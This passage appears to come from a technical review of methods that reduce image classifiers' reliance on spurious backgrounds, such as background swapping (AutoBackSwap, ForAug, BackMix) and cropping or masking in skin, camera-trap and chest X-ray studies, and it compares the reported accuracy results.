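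Swapping backgrounds only between images with the same label puts every waterbird in front of many new lakes, but water still predicts "waterbird" as well as it did before. Always using the other label's backgrounds creates a new shortcut, because water now predicts "landbird". Of the three methods, only swapping backgrounds across all labels stops the background from predicting the label.

Xiao and colleagues showed all of this in real networks by training a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9, their collection of nine broad classes, and testing it on the other versions. In the "next class" version, they put the classes in a fixed order and gave each object a background from the class after its own.

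| Backgrounds in training | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Same class | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Random class | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Next class | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |

Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on random-background test images to 71.5%, from 53.6% with ordinary training. Training with same-class backgrounds did not help (51.4%). The network trained on next-class backgrounds did well only when the test images followed the same rule. When shown only a background, it named the right class 8.2% of the time, less often than random guessing would (11.1%).

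Training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Training with same-class backgrounds, which keeps useful background information, still lowered it to 75.0%, so most of the drop seems to come from training only on cut-and-pasted pictures rather than from losing that information.

*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) tests the same principle by blending backgrounds instead of swapping them. In one version, every bird appears against a background that is half land and half water. The paper measures how much information the background gives about the label beyond what the bird gives, and finds that worst-group accuracy is higher when this amount is lower.

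### Two earlier methods

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, made two extra pictures from each training picture. A *factual* image keeps the object and changes the background. A *counterfactual* image keeps the background and fills in the place where the object was. (This is a narrower use of "counterfactual" than elsewhere in the field.) For a picture with label *y*, training minimises

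−log P(*y* | original) − log P(*y* | factual) − log(1 − P(*y* | counterfactual)).

The last term penalises the network for predicting "waterbird" when the image shows an empty lake. If the network assigns that label a probability of 90%, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. At 50%, it is 0.7.

On Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues tested the birds on their usual type of background and on the opposite type:

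| Training | Usual background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| With factual images (random noise as background) | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| With counterfactual images | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| With both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

The counterfactual images helped more but lowered accuracy on usual backgrounds. One likely reason is that this task has only two labels, so "not a waterbird" means "landbird". An empty lake is then labelled "landbird", which pushes the network towards associating water with landbirds.

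The method helped less elsewhere. On ImageNet-9, accuracy on images with random backgrounds rose from 51.5% to 58.2%. Chang's team did not train on swapped backgrounds there because the test images were made the same way, which would have given swapping an unfair advantage. They also tested the method on wildlife camera images from locations not used in training. The AUC rose only from 0.702 to 0.723 with both kinds of extra image, and to 0.708 with swapped backgrounds. Results varied by one or two points between training runs, so these gains are weak evidence that the method helps with real changes of scene.

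In *BackMix*, a more encouraging medical example, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise which of four standard heart views an ultrasound image shows. The scan fills a triangular sector, and the black area around it contains text and measurements that can reveal the view. BackMix pastes the sector from one image onto the surroundings of another. Any gap left by the second image's original sector is easy to fill because the surroundings are already black.

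Bransby and colleagues trained the network on images from one Boston hospital, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on images from 18 sites in 15 countries. BackMix raised accuracy on the outside images from 88.7% to 92.4% and lowered it on the hospital's own images from 97.7% to 96.9%. That small loss would be expected if the network had stopped using a shortcut that works at that hospital. Filling the background with black, noise or shuffled pixels during training raised accuracy on the outside images only to between 89.3% and 89.9%, perhaps because the test images still had their text and so looked unfamiliar.

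BackMix needs a mask for each image it edits, but it doesn't have to edit every training image. Masks for only 5% of them were enough to get over half of the full gain in outside accuracy, bringing it to 90.8%. Giving the edited images about twice the weight of the others in training raised the accuracy to 91.4%.

### How AutoBackSwap works

Automated Background Swapping, or AutoBackSwap, is the method that Roder and Schweighofer introduced in 2026. It avoids the need for a mask of every picture by training a small network to make the masks:

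1. A person divides a few hundred training pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the cells that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids and predicts one for every training picture.
3. The program cuts out each object, and an existing infilling network called AOT-GAN completes the background.
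4. The program rotates, resizes and shifts an object at random, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.
5. The classifier learns from these composites by ordinary training, with new combinations throughout.

In step 4, the ideal is to choose land or water with equal probability, but this requires somebody to label the backgrounds. AutoBackSwap instead chooses a *bird* label at random and takes a background from a picture with that label. Since 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, this also gives water about half the time. Choosing equally from all the backgrounds would give water only 26% of the time, but the choice would still be independent of the bird being pasted. Unsurprisingly, then, worst-group accuracy was nearly the same for all three rules, at 93.8%, 93.0% and 93.1%.

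The detector gives each cell a probability of containing the object, and AutoBackSwap applies two thresholds to it, for example 0.7 and 0.2. The program pastes only cells above 0.7, to avoid copying much of the old lake along with the duck. It erases every cell above 0.2 from the background, to remove the whole duck. A cell with a probability of 0.4 therefore appears in neither part. Roder and Schweighofer found that this worked better than a single mask. If part of the duck remains in the background, the infilling network may paint another duck there.

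### Results on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 on the whole Waterbirds training set and on a version without the minority groups. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Worst group, full data | Average, full data | Worst group, no minority groups | Average, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
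| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Leaving out the minority groups removes only 240 of the 4,795 pictures, but methods that depend on those groups then fail. Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error, and last-layer retraining refits the final layer on balanced data, so both need minority examples. AutoBackSwap creates its own pictures of waterbirds on land, so it loses less than one point and beats Chang's method by 13.1 points.

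Chang's method had exact masks of the birds and the same infilling network as AutoBackSwap, so poor masks can't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that Chang's method also trains on the original pictures, while AutoBackSwap trains only on composites. In the original pictures, the background predicts the label perfectly once the minority groups are removed.

When the training set contains examples from minority groups, AutoBackSwap beats last-layer retraining by only 2.3 points. A developer who has those examples and knows which group each belongs to may therefore not need to swap backgrounds.

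The Waterbirds results probably make background swapping look better than it is. The test pictures are birds pasted onto scenes, so AutoBackSwap is trained and tested on the same kind of picture, and the test can't show the loss of accuracy that Xiao's team found on natural photographs. The researchers also tuned all the methods using worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, which a developer with no minority examples couldn't do.

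With a vision transformer as the classifier, AutoBackSwap reached 90.8% on the worst group with the full data and 89.8% without the minority groups. Chang's method fell to 78.5% and 45.5%. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune any method for the transformer, so some of this gap may come from unsuitable settings.

### Dogs and vehicles

Two other benchmarks avoid the problem of pasted test pictures because an image generator produced each scene as a whole. Spawrious contains four breeds of dog in six settings, such as snow, jungle and beach. In its *one-to-one* tasks, 90% of each breed's training pictures have a background typical of that breed and 10% have a background that all breeds share. The typical backgrounds change places in the test. In the *many-to-many* tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, and the pairs swap in the test. These are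 the worst-group accuracies, including those of CLIP, which received no training on the task:

| Task | Ordinary training | Chang and colleagues' method | AutoBackSwap | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
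| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% |

AutoBackSwap clearly beats ordinary training on five of the six tasks. On the easy one-to-one task, it does not improve results for the worst group, and Chang's method and Group DRO (91.9%) both do better. Ordinary training already does well there, so there is less of a background problem to correct. Chang's method also scores higher on the hard many-to-many task, but AutoBackSwap's results varied by 6.6 points between runs, so that difference means little. AutoBackSwap's lead on the two medium tasks is also within the variation between runs.

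Roder and Schweighofer made the other benchmark, Spurious Vehicles. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, arranged like the many-to-many tasks. Ordinary training got 9.5% accuracy on the worst group, and none of the methods based on reweighting or on matching the groups did better. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%, and Chang's method, which again had full masks, reached 87.5%. AutoBackSwap rose to 90.1% with full masks, which outline the vehicle better than the detector's masks.

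### Which details matter

A few hundred roughly marked pictures were enough to train the detector. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped slightly when there were enough marked pictures, but 8-by-8 and 4-by-4 grids did substantially worse regardless of the number of marked pictures.

Whether a mask covers too much or too little matters more than the size of the error. Roder and Schweighofer used the exact outlines of the birds in Waterbirds to make grid masks with deliberate mistakes. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when they marked every cell that contained even one pixel of bird, but it fell sharply when they marked only the cells that the bird filled completely.

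Masks that are too large include a rim of the old background, which leaves a weak version of the shortcut. Masks that are too small do more harm because they damage both the cut-out and the background. They omit cells along the bird's outline that the bird only partly fills, so the cut-out loses the bill and feet that the classifier ought to learn from. Those parts stay in the background, which is then placed behind a bird with a different label.

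The quality of the infilling made little difference. AOT-GAN beat simpler fills, such as scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour, by about two points in worst-group accuracy. Plain grey and random noise did worst. The independence rule suggests why quality mattered so little. The program chose the background without regard to the new bird, so even if a badly filled hole shows that the picture used to contain a duck, it carries no information about the new label.

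Infilling matters more in Chang's counterfactual images, because every image with a filled hole is labelled "not *y*" and a network could learn to recognise the filling. When Chang's team filled the holes in ImageNet-9 images with tiles of the surrounding scene, accuracy on random backgrounds fell from 51.5% to 46.5%, whereas filling them with a generative network raised it to 53.3%.

Some specialised images don't need infilling. *Bg-Mix* (2026), a method for electron microscope images, can take the largest square that contains no object and enlarge it to fill the frame.

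### Swapping backgrounds in all of ImageNet

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to about 1.27 million ImageNet pictures without any hand-marked objects. A general segmentation model found each object from its class name and produced up to three masks. Six trained classifiers then helped choose the best mask, favouring one if they could recognise the object alone but not the background alone. ForAug also varies the object's size and position.

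Nauen and colleagues built the method up in stages, using a small vision transformer that reached 79.1% with ordinary training:

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Objects pasted onto complete photographs, varied in size | 43.0% |
| The same, with the old objects removed and the holes filled | 68.7% |
| The same, mixed with original photographs | 81.2% |
| Final version, with smoother edges and poor backgrounds removed | 81.4% |

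Removing the old object from the background raised accuracy from 43.0% to 68.7%, so this step is essential, although the method used to fill the hole is not. If the old object stays, a picture might show a dog pasted beside a cat and have no clear label. The network trained only on composites was about ten points less accurate than one trained ordinarily, a loss similar to the one Xiao's team saw. Adding original photographs more than made up for this loss.

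But original photographs bring the shortcut back. In a two-label dataset where the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, a training set with a share *p* of originals has an agreement of

α = 0.95*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

When half the images are originals, α is 0.725. In the two-feature model described earlier, the shortcut would then have to be more than 2.2 times as strong as the core feature to dominate, compared with 1.1 times before swapping. The mixture therefore weakens the shortcut considerably but doesn't remove it. ForAug increases the share of originals during training, and it isn't clear how much of the shortcut the network relearns towards the end.

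The gain in ordinary accuracy from replacing backgrounds depended on the augmentation already used in training. It reached 6 points for a mid-sized transformer trained with only basic augmentation (random changes such as cropping and flipping). ResNet-50 gained 0.5 points. DeiT-S and DeiT-B, two transformers trained with much stronger augmentation, gained nothing.

Training with ForAug made DeiT-S less dependent on the background, although its accuracy on ImageNet did not improve. Nauen's team tested models on Corner-Cases, an existing dataset of objects pasted onto their own backgrounds and onto random ones. For the largest objects, placed in the centre, DeiT-S got 73.3% on their own backgrounds and 58.8% on random ones after ordinary training, a gap of 14.5 points. With ForAug it got 73.2% and 62.3%, a gap of 10.9 points.

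Nauen and colleagues also compared background sources on the smaller TinyImageNet dataset. A small transformer reached 69.9% accuracy when each object kept its own filled-in background, 75.5% with backgrounds from the same class, and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. Same-class backgrounds seem to help more here than they did for Xiao's team, but the tests differ. TinyImageNet's test images have their natural backgrounds, so a network can benefit from varied training backgrounds while still using the background as a clue.

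### Generated backgrounds

An image generator can paint new backgrounds instead of taking them from other pictures. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, gave each bird in the Waterbirds dataset four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. They also kept the original pictures, so the correlation is weaker but still present. If every painted scene is usable, waterbirds fall from 85% to about 30% of the pictures with water, and rise from 2% to about 17% of those with land.

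The network then learned similar internal representations for pictures of the same bird in different scenes, and was finally trained with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, or 89.6% without the matching step. Yadav and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are not enough on their own. Their comparison table lists Group DRO with no generated pictures at 91.6%, which suggests that adding the pictures without the matching step may even lower accuracy. But Roder and Schweighofer measured only 82.2% for Group DRO, so small differences between papers mean very little.

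Image generators don't always produce the background the developer wants. *MaskMedPaint* (2024) used one to put birds from the Waterbirds dataset on the opposite type of background. A classifier trained to check the results counted 59.8% of the waterbird edits and 37.2% of the landbird edits as successful. Training on the new images still helped the bird classifier rely on the bird, as expected if weakening the correlation between bird and background is often sufficient.

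Other methods use generators more selectively. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) finds the regions that a trained classifier wrongly focuses on and generates new training pictures from them. *DDB* (2025) edits selected regions to create examples of scarce groups. Yadav's team criticise DDB for editing the main object but leaving the original background, along with any clues in it.

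Nauen and colleagues argue for taking backgrounds from other real images rather than generating them. Swapping backgrounds changes which objects and backgrounds appear together, but keeps the same collection of backgrounds, apart from the areas filled in where objects were removed. Generating backgrounds changes the collection too, and may favour certain kinds of scene. In a comparison on ten ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 reached 91.7% accuracy with their swapping method, ForAug, and 89.8% with AGA, which generates backgrounds from text prompts. For a small transformer, the difference was within the variation between runs. Preparation took 2.5 hours on one graphics processor for ForAug and 99.8 hours for AGA, and generation time grows with every new picture.

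### Alternatives that need no masks

Developers routinely vary their training images in ways that don't require masks. *Mixup* blends two images and their labels. *CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. Roder and Schweighofer added both to ordinary training, along with random colour changes, and results were generally worse. On Waterbirds without minority groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. It hardly changed with the full data (74.9% to 74.3%), but fell on all six Spawrious tasks, in one case from 89.1% to 31.6%.

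On Waterbirds, accuracy on validation pictures was about the same with and without these changes, so the networks had not simply failed to learn. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the changes strengthen the bias towards backgrounds, but they did not test this. CutMix could plausibly do so by teaching the network that water alone is evidence of a waterbird. If a rectangle of empty lake from a duck picture covers a third of a new picture, the new label becomes one-third "waterbird".

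Results from other papers fit this explanation. In Bransby's ultrasound study, CutMix reduced the share of the Grad-CAM heatmap that fell on the heart sector from 79.5% to 73.2% on outside images, though accuracy rose slightly. Chang's team tried mixup without CutMix on Waterbirds and found almost no effect, with 76.7% on opposite backgrounds instead of 76.1%, so mixup alone is probably not the cause.

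Mixing images can help if the method accounts for the difference between object and background. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) describes LISA, which blends pictures that share a label but differ in background, or share a background but differ in label. Yadav and colleagues report that LISA reaches 89.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. However, LISA requires the background type of every picture and some pictures that break the correlation.

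A developer could also skip training and use a large general-purpose model. On Waterbirds, CLIP got 31.5% accuracy on the worst group and 60.0% on average. SAM 3, a segmentation model, got 38.0% and 64.1%. Qwen3-VL, which can follow written instructions, did better at 70.6% and 86.5%, but only when the prompt told it to ignore the background. All three did worse than a model trained in the ordinary way on the full data. But on Spawrious, CLIP beat every trained method on three of the six tasks.

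Roder and Schweighofer attribute the difference to the models' training data. It contains many pictures of dogs in all kinds of places, so these breeds have no strong link to a snowy or sandy background, whereas waterbirds appear mostly on water. The labels may also contribute, because "corgi" is a common caption and "landbird" is not. A model could recognise a woodpecker without connecting it to the word "landbird". Asking CLIP for the species and then sorting its answers into landbirds and waterbirds would help to separate the two explanations.

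## When does cropping or masking out irrelevant regions help?

Background swapping gives every training object a new background. A developer can also remove the background. *Cropping to the object* keeps a rectangle around the object and discards the rest of the picture, while *masking* blacks out everything outside the object's outline. *Random cropping* has a different purpose. It keeps a randomly chosen rectangle of the picture during training, regardless of where the object is.

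| Method | What it takes away | What it needs when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping to the object | Surroundings beyond the rectangle | A detector or a person to find the object |
| Masking | All the surroundings | An outline of the object in every picture |
| Random cropping | Any fixed position or size of the object | Nothing |
| Background swapping | The link between background and label | Nothing |

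AutoBackSwap uses its detector only to prepare training pictures, so a bad outline spoils just one picture among thousands. A model trained on masked X-rays, however, normally needs a mask for every new patient, and a bad mask can change that patient's diagnosis.

Cropping to the object also enlarges it, because most networks resize every picture to a fixed size. If accuracy rises after cropping, the cause may be the extra detail rather than the loss of a shortcut.

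### Surgical ink and skin lesions

Dermatologists often mark the skin near a suspicious lesion with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019) tested how the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device for the European market. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out by hand. *Sensitivity* is the share of melanomas that the classifier detected, and *specificity* is the share of harmless moles that it labeled harmless.

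| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The lesions are the same in all three rows, so the ink almost certainly caused the extra false alarms. Winkler's team suspect that ink was more common around melanomas in the training pictures. Cropping solved the problem without retraining, but the network still associates ink with cancer, so a crop that leaves ink in the picture would bring the false alarms back.

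The cropped pictures also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, which had no ink. Cropping must therefore have helped in some way other than removing ink, perhaps by enlarging the lesion or removing another misleading cue.

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), in *Crop it, but not too much*, separated cropping from masking. They trained networks on nine versions of three skin datasets. These are four of the results for the largest, which has 7,818 pictures:

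| Version, in training and testing | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 90.2% | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Healthy skin blacked out | 88.5% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 92.6% | 80.1% | 94.7% |
| Cropped, with healthy skin blacked out | 83.3% | 75.7% | 84.5% |

The last two versions show the lesion at the same size and differ only in whether they show the skin between the lesion's outline and the edges of the rectangle. Blacking out that skin lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Nunnari and colleagues think the network needs some healthy skin to recognise a harmless mole, since Grad-CAM often highlighted the skin around correctly classified moles. Alternatively, the automatic outlines may have cut off the edges of some lesions. Enlarging the outlines by 10% raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.4%, which fits both explanations.

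The gain from cropping is less certain than the loss from masking. Cropping alone made no significant difference on the two smaller datasets. On the large one, the cropped versions left out 173 pictures with very small outlines, so the comparison with full pictures isn't exact.

### Animals in front of fixed cameras

Wildlife researchers leave cameras in one place, so the same background appears in many pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied how well species classifiers work at locations they were not trained on. Tests on new pictures from the training cameras greatly overstate how well the models work at new locations, largely because the models learn the backgrounds, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains.

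The usual remedy is to crop the images. A detector such as MegaDetector finds the animals, and a second network classifies the species from the crops. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes SpeciesNet, which works this way and has more than 2,000 labels. SpeciesNet also filters its predictions by the camera's country. This restores some useful context as an explicit fact that people can check, so the network doesn't have to infer it from the vegetation.

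*Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) comes close to separating the effect of the background from that of extra detail. The study trained three networks to detect leprosy, using either crops of the animals or whole frames at 224 or 896 pixels square. Two of the networks did slightly better with the larger frames, which had 16 times as many pixels, but all three did best with crops. Extra detail alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain from cropping, although a distant chimpanzee can still get more pixels in a crop than in the larger frame.

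Cropping can raise accuracy, but it doesn't make a model work equally well everywhere. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), cropping raised accuracy by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three datasets, but performance at new locations was still about 15% lower. The rectangle around an animal includes some background, so the model may still partly rely on the background. New locations can also differ in lighting and camera angle, which cropping doesn't address.

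### Lungs in chest X-rays

Azimi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation*, used a segmentation network to find the lungs and cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around them. They trained one classifier on full X-rays and another on the crops, to separate normal X-rays from those showing pneumonia or COVID-19. Then they tested both classifiers on both versions of 1,579 other X-rays:

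| Training pictures | Accuracy on full X-rays | Accuracy on crops |
|---|---|---|
| Full X-rays | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Crops | 92.8% | 94.6% |

The classifiers trained on full and cropped X-rays performed about equally well when each was tested on the kind of image it was trained on. But the classifier trained on full X-rays did much worse on crops, mainly because it labeled more healthy lungs abnormal. Azimi and colleagues conclude that it had been using irrelevant regions, and Grad-CAM highlighted the spine and breastbone in some of its predictions.

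Cropping also enlarges the lungs, which could have hurt the performance of a classifier trained only on full X-rays. But the classifier trained on crops and tested on full X-rays, where the lungs are smaller, lost only 1.8 points. A developer might train a model on crops and use it on full X-rays without segmenting them, but it would miss more cases, since sensitivity fell from 93.1% to 86.0%.

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, masked everything outside the lungs in 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. This made their classifiers worse. A VGG16 network's F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) The team still preferred the models given masked X-rays, because heatmaps showed that the models given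 unmasked ones used text printed on the images.

To test whether masking had removed the differences between sources, they trained networks to identify the source of each X-ray. VGG16's average F1 for the two main sources fell from 0.93 to 0.78, so masking weakened the signal without removing it. One source supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 X-rays, so recognising that source helps a network predict the diagnosis. But real signs of COVID-19 also help a network identify the source, so these figures can't show how much of the 0.78 comes from a shortcut.

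The most useful test would use COVID-19 X-rays from sources the model hadn't seen in training. Teixeira and colleagues ran this test with masked X-rays, and their best network reached an average F1 of 0.74. They didn't run it with full X-rays, so we can't tell from this result whether masking helped.

A lower score after masking can mean that the model has lost a shortcut or that it has lost real signs of disease. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) compared two widths of mask. They adapted MedSAM, a general segmentation model for medical images, to outline lungs, and applied it to 10,486 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifiers looked for masses, nodules, pneumonia, fluid in the lungs and scarring. The tight masks came from expanding the outline by 15 pixels and the loose ones from expanding it by 50. These are average AUCs over five random splits of the data:

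| Network and task | Original | Tight mask | Loose mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, average of five abnormalities | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| DenseNet-121, average of five abnormalities | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| ResNet-50, pneumonia only | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| ResNet-50, recognising normal X-rays | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 |
| DenseNet-121, recognising normal X-rays | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.773 |

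Tight masks lowered the average for both networks, and loose masks recovered most of the drop. Miao and colleagues recommend loose masks for identifying normal X-rays, but loose masks improved this in only one of the two networks. All the differences are small.

The study is also better at showing the harm of masking than its benefit, because the test X-rays came from the same collection as the training X-rays and so probably contained the same shortcuts. Some patients may also have appeared in both sets. This overlap might affect the comparison if a full X-ray makes a patient easier to recognise than a picture of the lungs alone, although Miao's team argue that it doesn't, because every model used the same splits.

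Masking out everything except the lungs, the heart and the area between them, with a small margin, would lose very little evidence of disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines such a region, which on average contained 99.0%, 98.0% and 96.3% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal in three datasets. The mask would remove text in the corners of the image, but not a shortcut near the heart or spine.

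### Good scores with the lungs hidden

Some researchers test for shortcuts by hiding the relevant part of the image. In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained networks to recognise five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. In one version, they covered the lungs with a rectangle in both training and testing. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple classifiers given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the visible margins must contain other clues.

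Nunnari and colleagues cite a similar result for skin lesions. Bissoto's team hid the central 70% of each picture, which would usually cover the whole lesion, and a network still reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on full pictures.

Such results prove that the rest of the picture contains information about the label, but not that a model trained on complete pictures uses it. Nunnari's team did the reverse and blacked out the outer 30% of each picture. The AUC was 0.940, not significantly different from the 0.944 for full pictures. Apparently, a network can learn from the border when it has nothing else but doesn't need it when the lesion is visible.

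Sourget and colleagues trained networks on full X-rays and hid parts of the images only during testing. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This shows that they could use the surroundings, but some of that use may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lung outlines and fluid around the lungs can extend past them. Lungs cut out against a black background are also unfamiliar to the networks, so missingness bias may have lowered the lungs-only scores. Scores rose considerably when the researchers kept a whole rectangle around the lungs, which includes the heart.

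Sourget's team found less sign of a shortcut in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these photographs to diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on full photographs had an AUC of 0.68, while networks given only the disc reached 0.78. With a rectangle over the disc, the AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Removing everything except the disc therefore helped here, although the dataset has only 1,345 photographs.

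### When masks and crops bring their own errors

A mask can reveal the label by its shape. When Sourget and colleagues removed the exact disc instead of a rectangle, the AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.58, perhaps because the hole showed the disc's size and shape, although the dataset was so small that the difference could also be due to chance. The same problem could arise with lungs, since a large heart or a pool of fluid changes their visible outline. A developer can check by training a classifier on the black-and-white outlines alone. If it does better than guessing, the mask carries information about the label. That may be acceptable for a label such as "enlarged heart", which describes size.

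Cropping and masking don't remove a shortcut inside the region they keep. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, studied classifiers for collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat this condition by inserting a drain, a tube that shows on the X-ray and may lie inside the region a lung mask keeps. The AUC was 0.85 when all patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.77 when none did. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses that were easier to see, so the drains may not explain the whole gap. Still, the classifier did worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

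Segmentation is also less reliable for sick patients. Azimi's team found that their segmentation network did not find exactly two lung regions in 3.4% of the abnormal X-rays and 0.5% of the normal ones. With an older network, the figures were 5.3% and 0.7%. Some of these errors are harmless, such as one lung split into two pieces. But pneumonia makes parts of a lung look white, like the tissue around it, and a segmentation network may leave those parts out. A tight mask would then remove the evidence of disease and leave only the healthy-looking parts. Azimi and colleagues cropped to a rectangle partly to avoid this.

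The network that draws the masks can also learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports one that comes from cropping. Skin datasets usually show the lesion in the centre. Many segmentation networks surround each picture with zeros to keep the output the same size as the input. These zeros make pixels near the edge recognisable, and because those pixels almost always show healthy skin in training, the network learns to label anything near the edge as healthy.

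Lin's team cut pictures into quarters, which often put the lesion at an edge. A network trained on the original pictures failed to outline the parts of the lesion near the border, but a network trained on randomly chosen quarters did not have this problem. The researchers suspect that vision transformers could learn a similar shortcut, because these models record the position of each patch, but the team did not test this.

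They found another shortcut in pregnancy ultrasound scans, where a segmentation network had come to rely on the text and measuring marks that clinicians add. When the researchers erased the marks, the overlap between the network's outline of the fetal head and the correct outline fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Erasing can leave traces, but recordings of real examinations supported the result. In these recordings, the network's outlines shifted while a clinician added marks to a frozen image, even though the anatomy stayed the same.

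### Random cropping helps some classes and harms others

Random cropping helps with shortcuts that depend on position, such as the one Lin's team found. It doesn't break the link between background and label, and can strengthen that link. Suppose a small duck floats on a lake, a quarter of the way in from the left and top of the picture, and each crop keeps half the picture's width and half its height. Only a quarter of the crops contain the duck. The rest show only the lake but are still labeled "waterbird".

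Developers use random cropping because it usually raises average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for some classes. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compares ImageNet networks trained with random crops and with fixed central crops. In a typical comparison, random cropping lowered accuracy for 12.3% of the classes. Accuracy fell by 22.0 points for "cassette player" and 21.2 points for "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, and both classes did worse in all 25 comparisons. "Indian elephant" did worse in 80% of comparisons, losing 7.2 points on average in those. The paper found no pattern in the classes affected.

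Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun drew wider attention to the problem in 2022, in a paper on how the effects of augmentation depend on the class. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) follows up their work with four networks for each crop size, where they had used 20. It sets the crop size by

new side = old side × (1 − α),

so α = 0.5 keeps only a quarter of the picture's area. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Most of the affected classes are ambiguous, often appear together in one picture, or differ only in fine details. A crop can easily remove the detail that separates two such classes. Some of the measured losses also come from pictures that deserve more than one label, where the network's answer was reasonable but counted as wrong.

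### Choosing between cropping, masking and swapping

A developer can mark the relevant region without removing the rest. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, had radiologists draw boxes around the signs of disease in 34,501 chest X-rays. One network, CheXDet, learned to find the boxes as well as name the disease, and it needs no boxes when in use. Another, CheXNet, learned only from labels for whole X-rays. CheXNet's AUC for fractures was 0.93 on X-rays from its own hospital, but 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside datasets, where CheXDet reached 0.67 and 0.78. The two networks also differ in design and picture size, so the boxes may not explain all of the difference.

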